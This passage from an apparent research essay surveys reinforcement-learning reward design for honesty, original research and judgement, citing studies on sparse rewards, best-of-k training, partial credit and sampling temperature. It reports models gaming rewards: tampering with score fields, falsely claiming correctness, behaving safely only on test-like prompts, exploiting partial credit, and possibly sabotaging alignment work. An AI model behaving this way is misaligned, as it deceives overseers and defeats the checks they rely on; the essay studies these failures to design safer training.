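Training agents on reviewers' approval would make this worse. Suppose that out of 100 flawed papers, 90 have obvious errors and 10 have subtle ones, and that reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Nine papers of each kind pass review, so the share of flawed papers with subtle errors rises from 10% to 50%. If approval is the reward, the average reward is 0.1 for an obviously wrong paper and 0.9 for a subtly wrong one, which is almost as much as the 1 for a correct paper that always passes. Sharpening is enough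 to cause this problem if the model already makes subtle errors. Expansion could also add errors that no reviewer has seen.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research is also full of errors and that science usually corrects them over time, but they think that in alignment, developers could deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. Their argument is convincing as a warning, but nobody has yet shown that reviewers miss more errors in AI-written alignment research than in human work. The reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study caught serious flaws in both AI-written papers. Bowkis and colleagues agree that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, but expect errors to become harder to catch.

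#### Using experiments to improve judgement

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, is more hopeful that empirical research can help with the rest. He distinguishes evaluating the research an AI produces, for example through debate between models, from evaluating the process that produced it, which includes studying how training generalises and what happens inside the model. Automated researchers could test and improve both kinds of evaluation, since much of that work is empirical.

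For example, agents could hide errors in research papers and measure which review methods help people find them, an experiment that Bowkis and colleagues also propose. This would provide a score for part of the problem. The score's value depends on whether planted errors resemble the ones models make naturally, which is itself a conceptual question. Carlsmith also considers the possibility that the agents are scheming, in which case developers would have to worry about deliberate sabotage as well as honest mistakes.

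A LessWrong commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests that if ordinary science depends heavily on conceptual work, training on experimental feedback alone won't produce a good AI scientist unless it happens to improve conceptual work too. If it doesn't, developers would have a commercial reason to find another way to teach conceptual work. But if reward only sharpens, rewarding conceptual work would only draw out ability the model already had.

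The experiment with the novelty filter suggests that agents may already be able to produce more useful conceptual ideas than they normally offer. But those ideas were training methods, which the researchers could test in about an hour. There is little evidence that current agents can reliably choose what to measure or recognise when a standard test does not measure what matters.

### Whether a model can help align itself

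Current models already have many of the skills needed for direct alignment work, such as checking training data and monitoring other models. In an extreme version of this work, Cotton-Barratt imagines an AI system that reflects on each change to itself and accepts those that would make it more aligned. The system would need to care about being aligned and be honest with itself, but it wouldn't need perfect values at the start.

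For automated alignment research, a model must already have the right motive as well as the skills. Developers can test whether it spots harmful training examples, but they will find it much harder to tell whether, when nobody is checking, it would remove examples that favour its own bad tendencies. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that developers may struggle to be confident that the starting point is good enough. Even a good starting point offers less assurance if training can create new dispositions.

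Researchers could study this by giving a model a known bad trait and asking it to choose training data for a successor, without telling it that they will test for the trait. They would then compare that successor with one trained on data chosen by an otherwise identical model without the trait. If the trait appeared more often in the first successor, the model's flaws would have affected its alignment work, even if its choices had looked reasonable to a reviewer.

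## What follows for the design of reward signals

Developers designing a reward decide which answers score well. They also choose the practice problems, the contents of the prompts and how randomly the model samples, and these choices determine which answers the grader scores. The right choices depend on whether successes are too rare, training narrows the model too much, or the model can fool the grader. But most remedies for rare successes and narrowing also help the model find ways to fool the grader.

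### When successes are too rare to sample

The simplest remedy is to add easier problems, but only some of them help. In the graph-search task from *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, the model must find a path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to the end of one of its ten branches, each ten nodes long. The model eventually learned to solve these graphs when training also included graphs with five branches of five nodes. Adding graphs with only two branches didn't help, because the model learned to try two branches and then answer. Nor did adding graphs with branches of only two nodes, because the model could look up the answer without searching. A mixture of all the sizes worked, so developers may not need to guess which size will help. The evidence comes from one small model and one kind of puzzle.

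#### Worked examples that disappear

When easier problems aren't enough, developers can show the model solutions. Cai and colleagues did this in their curriculum by fine-tuning on a few teacher-written solutions. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) puts the solutions in the prompt instead. At the start of training, a randomly chosen half of the prompts begin with two solved examples of the same kind of task. This share falls steadily to zero by the end of training.

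The examples only have to make success common enough for reward to reinforce it. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model put 1.3% of word lists in alphabetical order without examples and 8.7% with them. If all the lists were equally hard, this would raise the chance of at least one success in a group of eight attempts from about 10% to 52%. After training with examples, the model sorted 75.7% of new lists correctly without them, compared with 53.3% after ordinary GRPO.

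The method beat ordinary GRPO on all five kinds of puzzle for both models tested, by 1.3 to 22.3 points. It also helped a 7-billion-parameter model write programs in Q, a language for financial databases that is rare in pretraining text. With the method, 26.3% of programs passed every test, compared with 5.0% with ordinary GRPO. But with a different algorithm, accuracy fell on two of the five puzzles, from 8.7% to 1.7% on one of them. Agashe and colleagues think the examples have to suit the task. They report only single-attempt accuracy, so the results don't show whether the method expanded the model's repertoire.

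#### Partial credit

Partial credit rewards an answer for meeting some of the requirements, such as passing three of five tests. Attempts that all fail can then get different scores, and GRPO can learn from the differences. But the model may keep producing partly correct answers without learning to produce fully correct ones. In the Q experiment, both methods used partial credit, with a bonus for passing every test. After training with ordinary GRPO, the model wrote programs that were valid Q 89% of the time and passed 27% of the tests on average, but few passed all five.

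Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, used partial credit only as a warm-up. They adapted an old computer game in which the player builds a machine that sorts robots by coloured patterns, and invented a programming language for it that no model could have seen. In one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. It learned nothing from training that rewarded only complete solutions. With partial credit, its progress levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of its programs fully correct.

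Sun and colleagues first gave partial credit, then rewarded only complete solutions. After the switch, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps before rising to nearly 100%. This result is good evidence of expansion at a budget of 128 attempts. The long delay is also a reason not to stop such runs early.

Partial credit worked here because programs that failed could still pass different numbers of tests. The graph-search experiments also tried to reward partial progress, but they measured it by how often a model could complete the path from a given step. When that model never completed a path, every step got the same score. Measuring with a stronger model produced scores that differed between steps, but training still failed.

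On ordinary programming problems, partial credit seems to have no lasting benefit. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) compared it with all-or-nothing reward for three models. In the main experiment, partial credit sped up early learning but hardly changed final single-attempt accuracy. In all four comparisons, it lowered the share of problems solved within 16 attempts by about 2 percentage points. Switching from partial credit to all-or-nothing reward a third of the way through training didn't noticeably help.

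The results probably differ because all-or-nothing reward already worked in Li and colleagues' setting. In their main experiment, the model trained with it solved about 77% of the training problems at least once, so partial credit had less to add. Li and colleagues also found that the number of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being right. Partial credit may therefore reinforce a crude program that passes most tests by brute force over a nearly correct one that fails most of them because of a small bug.

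#### Sampling more randomly on hard problems

Oh and colleagues leave the reward alone and change the sampling temperature. Their method, posterior-tempered group sampling (PTGS), keeps a running estimate s of the model's success rate on each problem and compares it with a target g. The temperature for the next group of attempts is

T = τʰ, where h = (g − s)/g if s is at most g, and h = (g − s)/(1 − g) otherwise.

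With τ = 1.5 and g = 0.5, a problem the model solves 10% of the time gets a temperature of 1.38, and one it solves 90% of the time gets 0.72. The model therefore explores on hard problems and relies on approaches that already work on easy ones. The target rises to 0.5 during training because a group is most likely to contain both successes and failures when the success rate is one half.

PTGS is the sampling change that recovered part of the lost coverage in the two puzzle games described earlier. Each cell below gives the result with ordinary sampling, then with PTGS.

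| Game and algorithm | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 128 attempts | Base model within 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, PPO | 46.5% → 61.1% | 55.0% → 69.7% | 76.6% |
| Sokoban, GRPO | 36.5% → 39.1% | 55.3% → 72.5% | 76.6% |
| FrozenLake, PPO | 63.7% → 65.0% | 74.1% → 80.0% | 89.1% |
| FrozenLake, GRPO | 63.4% → 67.3% | 77.8% → 81.2% | 89.1% |

Both measures improved in every case, although coverage stayed below the base model's. The method relies on extra randomness making success more likely on hard problems, which Oh and colleagues state as an assumption of their theoretical argument. This assumption seems plausible when the model keeps repeating the same mistake, but less so when the solution is a long, exact sequence that a single odd token would spoil. They also report that their PPO training with PTGS left fewer problems with no successes.

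### When training narrows the model

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, so it does nothing to preserve a rare solution once a common one works. Developers can instead reward the best of k attempts. Suppose a model faces one easy problem and one hard one, and training could produce either of two policies.

| Policy | Success on easy problem | Success on hard problem | Average, one attempt | Average, best of four |
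|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Generalist | 70% | 20% | 45% | 79% |

Average reward favours the specialist, and best-of-four reward favours the generalist. The reason is that pass@k rises with p, the success rate of a single attempt, at the rate

k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹.

For k = 4, this rate is about 2.9 when the model succeeds 10% of the time and 0.004 when it succeeds 90% of the time. A small improvement on the hard problem therefore counts about 700 times as much as the same improvement on the easy one, whereas the two count equally under average reward.

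Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, worked out the best possible policy for this objective when there is also a penalty for moving away from the base model. It has the same form as the optimum for ordinary reward, except that the reward for a success is multiplied by k(1 − p\*)ᵏ⁻¹, where p\* is the success rate of the best policy itself. Writing p₀ for the base model's success rate, p\* solves

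k(1 − p\*)ᵏ⁻¹ = β log[p\*(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p\*))].

With the penalty coefficient β at 0.1, the equation gives these success rates for a single attempt:

| Success rate of base model | Optimum for average reward | Optimum for best of four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.2% | 31% |
| 50% | over 99.99% | 72% |

The best-of-four objective makes the rare behaviour far more common, but it leaves the model failing 28% of the time on a problem it could solve almost every time. At that failure rate, four attempts include at least one success 99% of the time, so making the model more reliable would barely raise the objective.

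#### KAPPO

Earlier methods for this objective need at least k new answers to each problem at every step. Matrenok and colleagues' method, KAPPO, gets the same effect by adjusting ordinary training. Before training, they sample a fixed set of answers from the base model to estimate its success rate on each problem. They then solve the equation for p\* and use the result to scale either the reward or the penalty for that problem. Training can then use as few as one new answer per problem at each step.

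They trained two models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems and tested them on AIME 2026, a competition newer than either model. Ordinary training helped most with single attempts, but its advantage over the starting model shrank as the number of attempts grew. Training for the best of two or four attempts usually sacrificed some single-attempt accuracy but did better when more attempts were allowed. In a separate comparison, KAPPO matched an existing best-of-k method while generating far fewer answers, and its preliminary sampling added at most 5% to the training time. Results on programming problems showed a similar pattern.

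Matrenok and colleagues note that higher coverage doesn't prove a model has found new strategies. Their mathematics also shows that if the base model has no chance of success, the optimum for any k is the base model unchanged. Best-of-k reward doesn't help GRPO when every attempt in a group fails, because even the best attempt gets no reward.

#### Best of k or worst of k

Best-of-k reward suits research when a checker can pick out the one good attempt, but it suits honesty badly because a user normally sees only one answer and gains nothing from an honest one the model didn't give. Developers who want reliable honesty could reward the worst of k attempts instead. If each attempt is honest with probability p, the chance that all k are honest is pᵏ, which rises with p at the rate kpᵏ⁻¹. For k = 4, this rate is about 2.9 at 90% honesty and 0.004 at 10%, the reverse of the best-of-four figures.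 Training would therefore push hard against the last few lapses, but hardly at all on questions where the model is rarely honest. Developers would first have to use average reward to raise honesty on those questions.

### When the model can fool the grader

A training algorithm treats a solution and a hack the same if they earn the same reward, so an aid that makes rare rewarded behaviour easier to find can make both easier to find. Suppose that on a hard problem the model finds a real solution once in 10,000 attempts and a hack once in 1,000. It will find the hack first about 91% of the time. If each problem gets 26 attempts, the chance of finding the hack is 2.6%. With an aid that makes both ten times as common, the model still finds the hack first about 91% of the time, but its chance of finding the hack within 26 attempts rises to 23%.

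In the toy model of a faithful solution and a hack described earlier, a hack that gets a higher reward always replaces the faithful solution eventually. An aid to exploration would then mainly make this happen sooner, possibly during a training run that would otherwise have ended first.

The risk varies between aids. Worked examples are probably the safest, because developers can check them and they point the model towards a known method. But they require known solutions, which is a problem for original research. Easier problems can teach a shortcut that fails later, as the graphs with two branches did, and if the grader also accepts the shortcut on hard problems, nothing corrects it. Higher temperature gives the model no direction, and PTGS raises the temperature where real success is rarest.

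Best-of-k reward has a similar weakness because it shifts training toward hard problems, where a pass is the weakest evidence that an answer is right. Suppose the grader passes 5% of wrong answers. If a model solves an easy problem 90% of the time, fewer than 1% of its passing answers are wrong. If it solves a hard problem 1% of the time, about 83% of its passing answers are wrong.

#### Hacks of the aid itself

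Models can also exploit the extra reward that an aid provides. *Agnostics* (2025) gave a 4-billion-parameter model a reward of 0.2 for a program that ran without an error but gave a wrong answer, and 1 for a program that passed every test. The model often wrote what it called a "draft", a program that printed something like "0" regardless of the problem. After training, it solved far fewer of the problems than a comparable model trained without partial credit.

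Partial credit has a payoff threshold similar to the one for bluffing. Suppose a program earns 1 for passing every test and 0.2 for running but giving a wrong answer. If a real attempt passes 10% of the time, gives a wrong answer 40% of the time, and crashes otherwise, it earns 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.18 on average. Printing "0" earns more, at 0.2 every time. The threshold can move during training, so developers may be able to use partial credit safely for a while and then cut it, as with the schedule for honesty rewards.

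Bonuses for variety have the same problem. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) points out that on hard problems such a bonus is much easier to earn than a reward for being right. Its method therefore caps the bonus and gives it only for correct answers. *CDE* (2025) describes a bonus for answers to which the model assigns low probability, and limits it to a fraction of the main reward. These rules stop a model from earning much for answers that are merely different. But if the grader marks a hack as correct, an unusual hack earns the bonus as well as the main reward.

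A stricter rule can keep partial credit from rewarding changes that break existing software. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), an agent that modifies existing software earns a reward equal to the fraction of new requirements it meets, but only if all existing tests still pass. An agent that meets 3 of 12 requirements earns 0.25, while one that meets all 12 but breaks one of 100 existing tests earns nothing. The rule protects only the behavior that the tests cover, and a hack that passes both the new and existing tests still earns full reward.

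Encouraging exploration does not stop hacking either. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes training language models in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small simulated worlds for testing whether agents behave safely. In one world with an unsafe shortcut, a prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the model from settling on the shortcut but did not prevent it. Rewarding more random token choices either made no difference or turned the output into nonsense.

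#### Four games with loopholes

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning itself makes reward hacking more common. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a related model trained with much more reinforcement learning, on the same tool-use tasks. R1-Zero hacked substantially more often. The models' training also differs in other ways, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

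*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, tests the cause more directly. The researchers trained models in four "vulnerability games", each with a deliberate loophole, and never told the models to exploit it. IBM Research describes the games in *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*.

| Game | Loophole | What models learned to do |
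|---|---|---|
| Conditional compliance | Writing style shows whether a prompt resembles a test | Behave safely only on prompts that resemble tests |
| Self-grading | The model reports whether its answer is right, and audits are rare | Claim to be right regardless |
| Summarising | The score counts words shared with a reference text | Copy text that matches but makes a worse summary |
| Reward tampering | The model can write to the field that holds its score | Change the score |

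Models often learned the exploits, and their scores on the intended task sometimes stayed the same or improved. In those cases, developers who watched only the scores would not have noticed the exploits.

How the models found the exploits matters for the choice of aids. According to IBM Research, they found the exploits for self-grading and conditional compliance by chance, and reward then amplified them. Aids to exploration would probably have led the models to such exploits sooner. In the summarising game, cheating raised the score from the beginning, so the model hardly needed to explore, and only a better scoring method would have helped.

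The exploits also transfer, but in "structured but limited ways", according to the paper's abstract. That is a better guide than IBM Research's less cautious comparison of the exploits to general skills that carry over to new tasks. Other models picked up exploits by imitating the outputs of a model that had learned them. In several cases, an exploit lasted longer when learned through reinforcement learning than when learned by imitation. Developers who use one model's answers to train the next should therefore check the answers for exploits, even if the first model scores well.

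A model might also withhold some behaviour from its own samples, in which case reward could neither reinforce nor discourage it.

### Choosing a signal for each target

The table lists the recommended signal for each of the three targets under each view of what reward can do. Rows marked "every view" apply whichever view is right. Most of the recommendations are inferences from experiments on mathematics, code and puzzles, and few researchers have tested them on the targets themselves.

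| Target | View of reward | Advised signal | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | It selects | Make honest reports common through earlier training, then reward accurate reports on known outcomes | A motive of looking honest earns the same reward |
| Honesty | It builds | Use the same reward, but add new kinds of check during training | The model develops a deception that no check covers |
| Honesty | It depends on the parts | Restore missing admissions with examples, then reward them | The model admits failures only when prompted, or invents them |
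| Honesty | **Every view** | Make an honest answer pay more than a bluff, and aim for honesty in every attempt | The reward covers only statements that someone can check |
| Original research | It selects | Reward the best of k attempts, using a reliable checker | Ideas outside the model's repertoire stay out of reach |
| Original research | It builds | Start with easier problems and partial credit, then reward only full success | The model combines useful steps into a new hack |
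| Original research | It depends on the parts | Teach missing steps with worked examples, then reward whole projects | The examples steer the model towards known methods |
| Original research | **Every view** | Judge final results with a check that ignores partial credit and bonuses | A result can pass the check and still not matter |
| Better judgement | It selects | Use a few trusted labels, or reward consistent answers | The model settles on a consistent falsehood |
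| Better judgement | It builds | Reward correct predictions, starting with questions the model can partly answer | The skill may not carry over to questions without known outcomes |
| Better judgement | It depends on the parts | Train the model to weigh evidence and find flaws, with a critic to help the grader | The critic learns to persuade the grader of things that aren't true |
| Better judgement | **Every view** | Reward real outcomes where they exist, and leave out questions on which supervisors are unreliable | The remaining questions may be too few or too easy |

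For all three targets and under every view, developers should also sample the base model before adding any aid to exploration, using the budget they plan to use in training, and read some of the high-scoring answers. If real successes already turn up often enough, an aid may add more risk than benefit. If most of the high scores come from hacks, developers should fix the grader first, because any aid would make those hacks easier to find.
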